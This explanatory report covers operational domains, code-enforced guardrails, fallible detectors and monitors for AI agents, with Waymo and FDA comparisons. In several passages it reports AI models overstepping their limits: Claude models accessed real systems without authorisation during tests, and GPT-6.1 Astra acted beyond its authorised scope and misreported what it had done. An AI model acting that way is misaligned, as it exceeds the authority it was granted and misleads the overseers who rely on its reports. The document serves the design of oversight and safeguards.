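A limit written as a rule can still be inexact. AgentSpec also allows conditions such as "contains sensitive information". The software would apply a rule with that condition the same way every time, but whatever decides which messages are sensitive could make mistakes. A rule that depends on "verified family member" could also be applied wrongly if the list of verified family members is out of date.

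Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action in tests with simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the robots, precision was 95.56% and recall 70.96%, so the rules were seldom wrong when they intervened but missed about 29% of the cases they should have caught. A company that lets a model write its rules should have a person look for cases the rules don't cover, which is harder than checking the existing rules.

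### How many rules software can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examines how much of an agent's policy ordinary code can enforce. It calls such code a *symbolic guardrail*, as opposed to a neural guardrail, in which a second model evaluates the agent's actions. Symbolic guardrails can rule out violations that neural guardrails only make less likely, provided somebody has stated the requirement precisely enough to program.

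A review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents found that 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven benchmarks stated requirements that someone could verify, and in five of these the rules applied to the agent as a whole rather than to a single task. All five were for agents with a fixed job, which is consistent with the difficulty of declaring a domain for a general-purpose agent.

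Hong and colleagues then took the policies from two of these benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. They used language models to generate a third policy, for an agent that works with medical records. They set aside sentences that did not state a requirement for the agent, then judged which of the remaining requirements code could enforce.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
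|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The total depends a good deal on the medical policy. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. Hong and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because better programmers might find ways to enforce more. But three policies are a small sample, and a company's real rules could be vaguer than any of them.

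Simple code was enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. It checked the details of a tool call, restricted its format, asked the user to confirm, or showed a fixed message. An airline's cancellation tool, for example, can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not already left. The other five requirements needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking the order of the agent's actions or where information flows.

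The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways. A programmer could make this rule enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing.

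The researchers ran the agents with and without guardrails, and in both cases the agents' instructions contained the full policy. The table shows how often agents without guardrails broke at least one enforceable requirement and the share of tasks that agents completed on the first try.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Completed, no guardrails | Completed, with guardrails |
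|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users deliberately tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, violations rose to 62%, or 78% if the agent had only general-purpose web tools. With guardrails, the figure was zero in every case because, by design, they reject every call that breaks a programmed requirement. The zero does not cover requirements that code cannot enforce, and for the medical agent the researchers programmed only 23 of the 34 that code can enforce.

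The agents were also more useful with guardrails, which is more surprising because people often expect guardrails to get in an agent's way. The improvement was statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, whose rise from 68% to 70% amounts to one task out of 50. After reading the agents' records, Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because a blocked agent receives a message identifying the rule it broke and can try something else, whereas an agent without guardrails carries on to the wrong result.

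These models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules. GPT-5 already did much better than GPT-4o. But if a company can block payments above 5,000 euros with one line of code, it has little reason to rely on a model to stay under the limit.

The guarantee depends on the code receiving accurate information. To check who owned a ticket, the researchers also required the agent to supply the customer's ID when it cancels. An agent that supplied the wrong ID could get past this check without breaking the rule as programmed. For the invoice agent, the monitor should take the clerk's identity from the login system and the account number from the payment order, not from the agent's description of them.

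### What a fallible detector costs

For limits that code cannot check, the company might use a detector, such as a second model that reads each task and judges whether it is in scope. Suppose the detector catches 90% of tasks outside the domain and wrongly flags 5% of those inside. The next table applies these invented rates to the company's 10,000 tasks, 600 of them outside the domain, and to a more disciplined company with only 100 outside.

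| | 600 tasks outside | 100 tasks outside |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tasks caught | 540 | 90 |
| Inside tasks wrongly flagged | 470 of 9,400 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 1,010 | 585 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 53% | 15% |
| Outside tasks missed | 60 | 10 |

The detector is equally good in both companies, but in the disciplined one, more than five out of six alarms are false. If *p* is the share of tasks that are outside, the share of alarms that are right is

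0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

As *p*, the share of tasks outside the domain, falls toward zero, the correct alarms disappear, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all tasks were already inside the domain. Clerks who find that most alarms are false may start to approve flagged invoices without reading them, which would make the detector useless.

Each alarm also costs money. If a clerk handles each flagged invoice for 5 euros and makes no mistakes, the 1,010 alarms cost 5,050 euros. With failure rates of 8% outside the domain and 0.5% inside, they prevent about 46 failures, at roughly 110 euros each. In the disciplined company, the alarms cost 2,925 euros and prevent about ten failures, at roughly 300 euros each. Whether the alarms are worth paying for depends on what a failure costs. Both estimates assume that the tasks the detector misses are no more dangerous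 than those it catches. That may be too optimistic, because a document that leads the detector to make an error could well do the same to the agent.

The company can miss fewer outside invoices by running the exact checks first. Suppose 400 of the 600 outside invoices are over the limit of 5,000 euros. Code can stop all 400 payments without a false alarm, provided the agent has read the amounts correctly. The detector then has to find only the other 200. It catches 180 and misses 20, compared with the 60 it would have missed on its own.

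The exact check now catches most of the cases outside the domain, so only 180 of the detector's 650 remaining alarms are right, or 28%. A manager who looked at the detector alone might think it had deteriorated.

### Exits caused by the user, the environment or the agent

An alarm shows that the system has left its domain but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Invoice agent (invented) | Remedy |
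|---|---|---|
| User | A clerk submits a German invoice | Reject the invoice, explain why, and give the clerk another way to get it paid |
| Environment | The payment history goes offline while the agent is working | Detect the fault and hand the invoice to a person |
| Agent | An English invoice matches no order, so the agent creates an order to match it | Remove the agent's permission to create orders, and find out why the model did it |

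A vehicle's monitor is designed mainly to detect changes in the environment, such as rain or the end of a freeway. An agent that processes invoices can go beyond its authority in order to finish the job, even when the clerk has submitted a permitted invoice and every other system is working. Training the clerks or improving the check on incoming invoices would not prevent this.

Causes can also combine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. A configuration error had left a third-party test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Judged by that error alone, the environment was at fault.

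A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also partly blamed the models. The company was still investigating, but its preliminary view was that the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. If so, the models would still tend to behave this way after the configuration was corrected, even though they would no longer have the same opportunity.

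Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and to give a monitor the same information so that it can stop a run that goes out of scope. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a mistake leaves the internet reachable. The invoice developer could likewise write "do not pay German invoices" instead of "all invoices are in English".

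Exits of this kind can be very rare. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. A detector with the invented rates above would catch about five of the six but also flag about 7,050 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one harmless run in 26,000. When harms are this rare and serious, it makes more sense to block the action with an exact limit, such as a closed network connection, and use the detector as a backup.

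When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September of the same year, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Finding no violations in a test doesn't rule them out. For example, 100 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

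Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to act beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. A good result for one version was apparently not evidence about its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

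GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. To an agent, a missing order and a missing permission can look like the same sort of obstacle. The invoice developer wants the agent to search harder when it can't find the order, but to stop when it lacks permission. An exact limit on the agent's tools can enforce that difference even if the model does not reliably recognise it.

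Rai adds that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. A monitor that relied on the agent's summary could therefore miss that the agent had left its domain. The invoice company should compare the agent's summaries with the payment scheduler's records, which the agent has no permission to edit.

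## Agents whose uses change

The invoice company wrote down its agent's domain and tested the agent at one point in time. Since then, clerks have found new uses for it, the company has given it more tools, the developer has replaced the model, and suppliers have changed what they send. Each change undermines only some of the earlier evidence.

### Which evidence survives a change

| What changes | Example (invented) | Earlier evidence that still counts | What needs new evidence |
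|---|---|---|---|
| Users bring new tasks | Clerks submit German invoices | Results on English invoices | Performance on German invoices, and the overall failure rate |
| The deployer adds a tool or permission | The agent can make instant transfers | Results on reading invoices and matching them to orders | Whether the agent picks the right tool, and what a mistake now costs |
| The developer replaces the model | The agent runs on a newer model | The test invoices, their correct answers, and limits that ordinary code enforces | Every failure rate measured with the old model |
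| The world alters | More suppliers send photographs | The failure rate for each familiar kind of invoice | The overall failure rate, and performance on any new kind |

Of the ways an agent's use can change, new tasks affect earlier evidence the least. When people began using Codex for work other than software, for example, earlier results on coding still applied to coding. A new tool can also change how an agent does its old tasks. An agent that has always scheduled payments for English invoices may start to pay some of them instantly once it has a tool for instant payments.

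If conditions change, the company may be able to update its estimate without a new test. Suppose the agent fails on 0.3% of invoices sent as digital files and 2.3% of those sent as photographs (invented figures). If photographs rise from 10% to 30% of invoices, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. The company can calculate this only if it recorded failure rates for the two kinds separately.

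Engineers use *data drift* to mean a significant change from the data used for training. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, many methods can detect it, but deciding what to do next is harder. If the model needs retraining, the engineers also have to manage a change to the ODD, which is "costly and long". The rail engineers give no figures, but the table suggests one reason for the cost. Retraining produces a new model, so a change in the world that affected only some of the evidence can void every measured failure rate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want standard ways of handling ODDs to save engineering and validation time.

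Some changes in the world do not show up as drift. A dishonest supplier might learn that the agent applies a lower limit to a new supplier's first three invoices. It could deliver three small orders and then bill for a large order it never sends. Every invoice would look like those the agent had handled before.

### The invoice agent with a second language and a payment tool

Suppose the company adds German to the permitted languages and gives the agent a tool for instant transfers, because some suppliers offer a discount for same-day payment. The written domain had excluded both. The agent can now work in two languages and pay in two ways, but the company has tested only one of the four combinations.

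| | Scheduled payment | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| English invoice | Tested, provided the agent still chooses the scheduler when it should | Reading tested, payment not |
| German invoice | Payment tested, reading not | Neither tested |

Tests on English invoices could not have revealed some of the mistakes an agent can make with German ones. A German supplier writes 1,200 euros as "1.200,00", which an agent that has been handling Irish invoices might read as 1.20. Some protection carries over because the agent's checks compare the amount with the order and the account number with the supplier register, whatever the language.

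Instant transfers create a different problem, because clerks no longer have until the next working day to cancel a payment. If they used to catch half of the agent's wrong payments in that time, the company would now lose twice as much money at the same error rate.

The company could reduce testing by keeping German invoices on the scheduler for now. It would then need evidence about German invoices with scheduled payments and English invoices with instant transfers, but not about German invoices with instant transfers.

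### Why the new region needs about 600 tasks

The company wants to show that the agent fails on fewer than 0.5% of German invoices when it uses the scheduler. Suppose the true failure rate were exactly 0.5%. The agent would get each invoice right with probability 0.995, and *n* independent invoices in a row with probability 0.995^*n*. The company needs enough invoices to bring the chance of such a lucky run down to 5%:

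0.995^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% or more would process about 600 invoices without a failure at most one time in twenty. So after a run like that, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%, although this does not mean the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The company can allow for some failures if it tests more invoices.

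| Failures allowed | Invoices needed | Chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 75% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% |

The last column shows why a larger test may be worth paying for. An agent with one-fifth of the failure rate the company allows would still fail the 600-invoice test almost half the time. In the invented log, the agent fails on 0.5% of permitted English invoices. If it failed at the same rate on German invoices, it would fail the test about 95% of the time.

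Before it starts testing, the company has to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans to test 600 invoices and allow no failures, but finds one and extends the test to 950. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% can then pass with either no failures in 600 invoices or one in 950, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

The calculation also assumes that the test invoices are representative and independent. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) similarly advises makers of AI medical devices that test data should typically represent the patients and settings a device is for. The data should also be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

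The risk for the invoice company is that a few suppliers send most of the German invoices. Suppose 12 suppliers each send 50 invoices on a fixed template, and the agent reads each template either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The company would then have 12 independent tests instead of 600, and 12 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

Rare uses also take a long time to test. If 200 of every 10,000 tasks are German invoices, the company will process 30,000 tasks before it has seen 600 such invoices. Until then, a clerk can pay each German invoice by hand while the agent drafts a payment for it, and the company can compare the draft with the clerk's payment.

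A later model update may invalidate the result, because the 600 invoices tested only one model with particular instructions and tools. A newer model might be better on average and still misread "1.200,00". The company already has the invoices and the right answers, however, so it can repeat the test on the new model with little extra work.

This works only if the developer has not trained the new model on those invoices or adjusted it until it got them all right. The company also has to be careful if it uses the test to choose between models. If it tries five models that each get 0.5% of invoices wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass the test.

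### How Waymo adds cities, roads and weather

Robotaxi companies widen their domains in stages. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars, and the company must also prepare a safety case. By the same calculation as for the invoices, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of crash would rule out only rates above about one in 17,000 miles. The mileage therefore provides little evidence about rare, serious crashes, and the safety case has to provide other evidence.

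Waymo adds cities gradually. In Denver, it began testing with specialists behind the wheel in 2025 and took its first public riders in September 2026. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the service covered 60 square miles and that Waymo chose riders from a sign-up list. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo started carrying riders earlier in 2026 and opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

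Waymo may have permission to operate in a place long before it starts operating there. *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission approved the company's expansion across 18 counties in August 2026. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego, and was still validating its technology in Sacramento.

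Adding a type of road has been harder. Waymo had operated mainly on city streets, and Jacobs, in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*, describes how it first offered freeway rides to early-access users. Freeways have no pedestrians or complex junctions, but cars have to merge and react at higher speeds. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong in the spring of 2026.

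| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 June | Waymo began to update the software on 3,871 vehicles. |
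| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway driving. |
| 11 November | After new incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. |

In one of the later incidents, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these incidents came after Waymo's earlier corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show that it has fixed the problem before the DMV will consider letting it back on freeways. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covers only California.

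The California DMV barred Waymo from all freeways, even though the trouble was with construction zones and emergency vehicles. The broader ban makes sense if the cars cannot reliably recognise a construction zone, because they can tell from their maps when they are about to join a freeway. Waymo's cars can still use surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so the DMV did not consider the freeway failures a reason to end the whole service.

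Weather also limits where the cars can go. In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company describes four steps for adding snow:

1. Study the different conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, with snow, slush or ice on the road.
2. Adapt the system so that it can tell these surfaces apart and adjust its speed, acceleration and braking.
3. Test it on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation.
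4. Open the service with guidelines on when the cars will operate in local conditions.

Waymo does not give a failure rate that the system must meet before moving to the last step. It argues that one system can work in both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver, which would let evidence from one city count in another. But it does not rely on that argument alone. In late November 2026, two months after the Denver launch, Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

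Waymo has also had to narrow its domain because of floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It made this change while the permanent remedy was still in development.

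Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a later software update, and that cars blocked San Francisco intersections during heavy rain in November. When more storms approached the following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service in advance.

### Agreeing on changes before they happen

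The FDA lets makers of medical devices plan some changes in advance. A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to make a new submission. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The maker describes each change, explains how it will develop, test and introduce the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker also sets the pass criteria for the tests beforehand.

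In a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to work faster, as long as accuracy stays at or above a set level. The retrained model is 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker does not need a new submission. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan does not cover that change, which could affect safety, so the maker has to go back to the FDA.

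According to FDA staff, every change in a plan must keep the device within its existing intended use. The device should generally also stay within its *indications for use*, which state more specifically which conditions and patients it is for. Some changes to the indications may be acceptable, such as adding another compatible device. A plan can also provide for retraining on a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The maker of a skin-cancer detector could use a plan to improve it for patients with darker skin, but not to turn it into a device for choosing chemotherapy.

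To guard against gradual decline, the FDA also recommends that a maker compare each modified version of a device with the version that has none of the planned changes, not just with the most recent one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost half a percentage point of accuracy could all pass, even though together they made the device five points less accurate.

| | Waymo's expansion | FDA change plan |
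|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Waymo, within limits set by regulators | The FDA authorises the plan, and the maker then applies its criteria |
| What it can add | New cities, types of road and weather | Specific changes within the same intended use |
| What happens if a change goes badly in testing | Waymo keeps testing or leaves the condition out | The maker cannot introduce the change under the plan |
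| Main weakness | The company may widen the domain too soon | The maker has to foresee the change |

The invoice company and its developer could write a plan of this kind. For example, they might agree to add German after 600 drafts without a failure, and to adopt a new model once it passes the same tests. They could not plan for uses that clerks have not yet thought of. The plan should not include ranking job applications, because that would be a new purpose and could make the company a provider under EU law.

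### Can a general-purpose agent have a domain?

The invoice agent has one job, so its developer can at least try to anticipate how that job will change. With a general-purpose agent, there is an argument that nobody can fix a domain at all:

1. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose agent.
2. A domain requires a list of uses.
3. So nobody can fix a domain for a general-purpose agent.

The first premise is plausible, at least if the list has to include future uses. The second is more doubtful. A robotaxi's domain covers roads, speeds and weather, but not the passengers' reasons for travelling. Nobody could list all those reasons, but the domain doesn't need to include them because they don't affect how the car drives.

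An agent's use affects how well it performs, since an agent that is good at paying invoices may be bad at ranking CVs. A company could still avoid listing every possible use by listing only the tasks it permits and excluding everything else. But an agent restricted to five tasks, for example, is no longer a general-purpose agent in any useful sense, and somebody has to judge whether each request is one of the five.

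Limits on authority avoid this drawback because they aren't defined by task. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to 10,000 euros a week, edit copies of files but not the originals, and send messages only to colleagues. These limits also apply to tasks nobody has thought of. If the software enforces them, the agent's payments can't cost the company more than 10,000 euros a week, whatever staff use it for. So the second premise is false, and a company can declare a domain for a general-purpose agent.

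However, limits on the agent's authority are not evidence that it does anything well. An agent that can only read documents and write reports could still rank job applicants unfairly, and the personnel department might follow its ranking. The company needs evidence of how well the agent performs the tasks people give it. A more defensible version of the argument is therefore that nobody can *demonstrate* acceptable performance across a domain that includes every use of a general-purpose agent.

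Even a demonstration does not strictly require a list. The company could draw 600 tasks at random from the agent's log and have people check the results. If they found no failures, the company could claim a failure rate below 0.5% for its current mix of tasks. But that claim would hold only while the mix stayed the same, and the sample might not include a rare and dangerous use.

### Four responses to new uses

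When staff keep finding new uses for an agent, their company can refuse those uses, reassess the agent and widen its domain, authorise each deployment separately, or rely on safeguards that work for every use.

Refusal makes the most sense when a person can do the work cheaply and a mistake would be hard to undo, such as paying a bankrupt supplier twice. The company does not need to know why the agent fails or how often, just as Waymo did not need to solve flooding before it took its cars off the road. But if the agent never attempts German invoices, the company will never find out whether it can handle them. Letting the agent draft these payments without sending them would provide evidence.

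Reassessing the agent may be worth the cost if the use is common. Suppose checking 600 German drafts costs 3,000 euros, and the agent then saves 5 euros in clerk costs per invoice but fails on 0.5% of invoices. If the average failure costs 100 euros, failures cost 0.50 euros per invoice. The company then saves 4.50 euros per invoice and recovers the cost of the test after 667 invoices. If the average failure costs 1,200 euros, failures cost 6 euros per invoice, so the company would lose money by widening the domain even though the agent had passed the test. A target of 0.5% is good enough only if the average failure costs less than 1,000 euros.

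The argument for authorising each deployment separately is that the same agent can be safe in a company where a senior accountant reviews exceptions and unsafe in one where nobody does. Khlaaf's argument for assessing each use also supports this. Similarly, Hunter (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, argues that engineers can analyse safety route by route because railways are well structured and repeatable. An agent that processes invoices every day is similarly repeatable, but an assistant that does something different every hour is not. Separate authorisation would also be expensive for a developer with thousands of customers, especially if every model update required another review.

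Refusal, reassessment and authorisation all depend on somebody noticing the new use. A spending cap works even if nobody notices, which is the best reason to rely on safeguards that hold across all uses. If ordinary code enforces the cap, it also keeps working when the model changes, but it may fail when the agent gets a new tool. If the company caps payments to each supplier at 10,000 euros a week in the scheduler and sets a separate cap of the same size in the instant-transfer tool, the agent could pay one supplier 20,000 euros in a week. The company has to apply a single cap to the combined payments.

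The invoice company could start with that shared cap, which limits the damage while the company gathers evidence about German invoices. It could bar the agent from handling job applications. If a subsidiary with different suppliers and no senior accountant also wanted the agent, the company should authorise that deployment separately.
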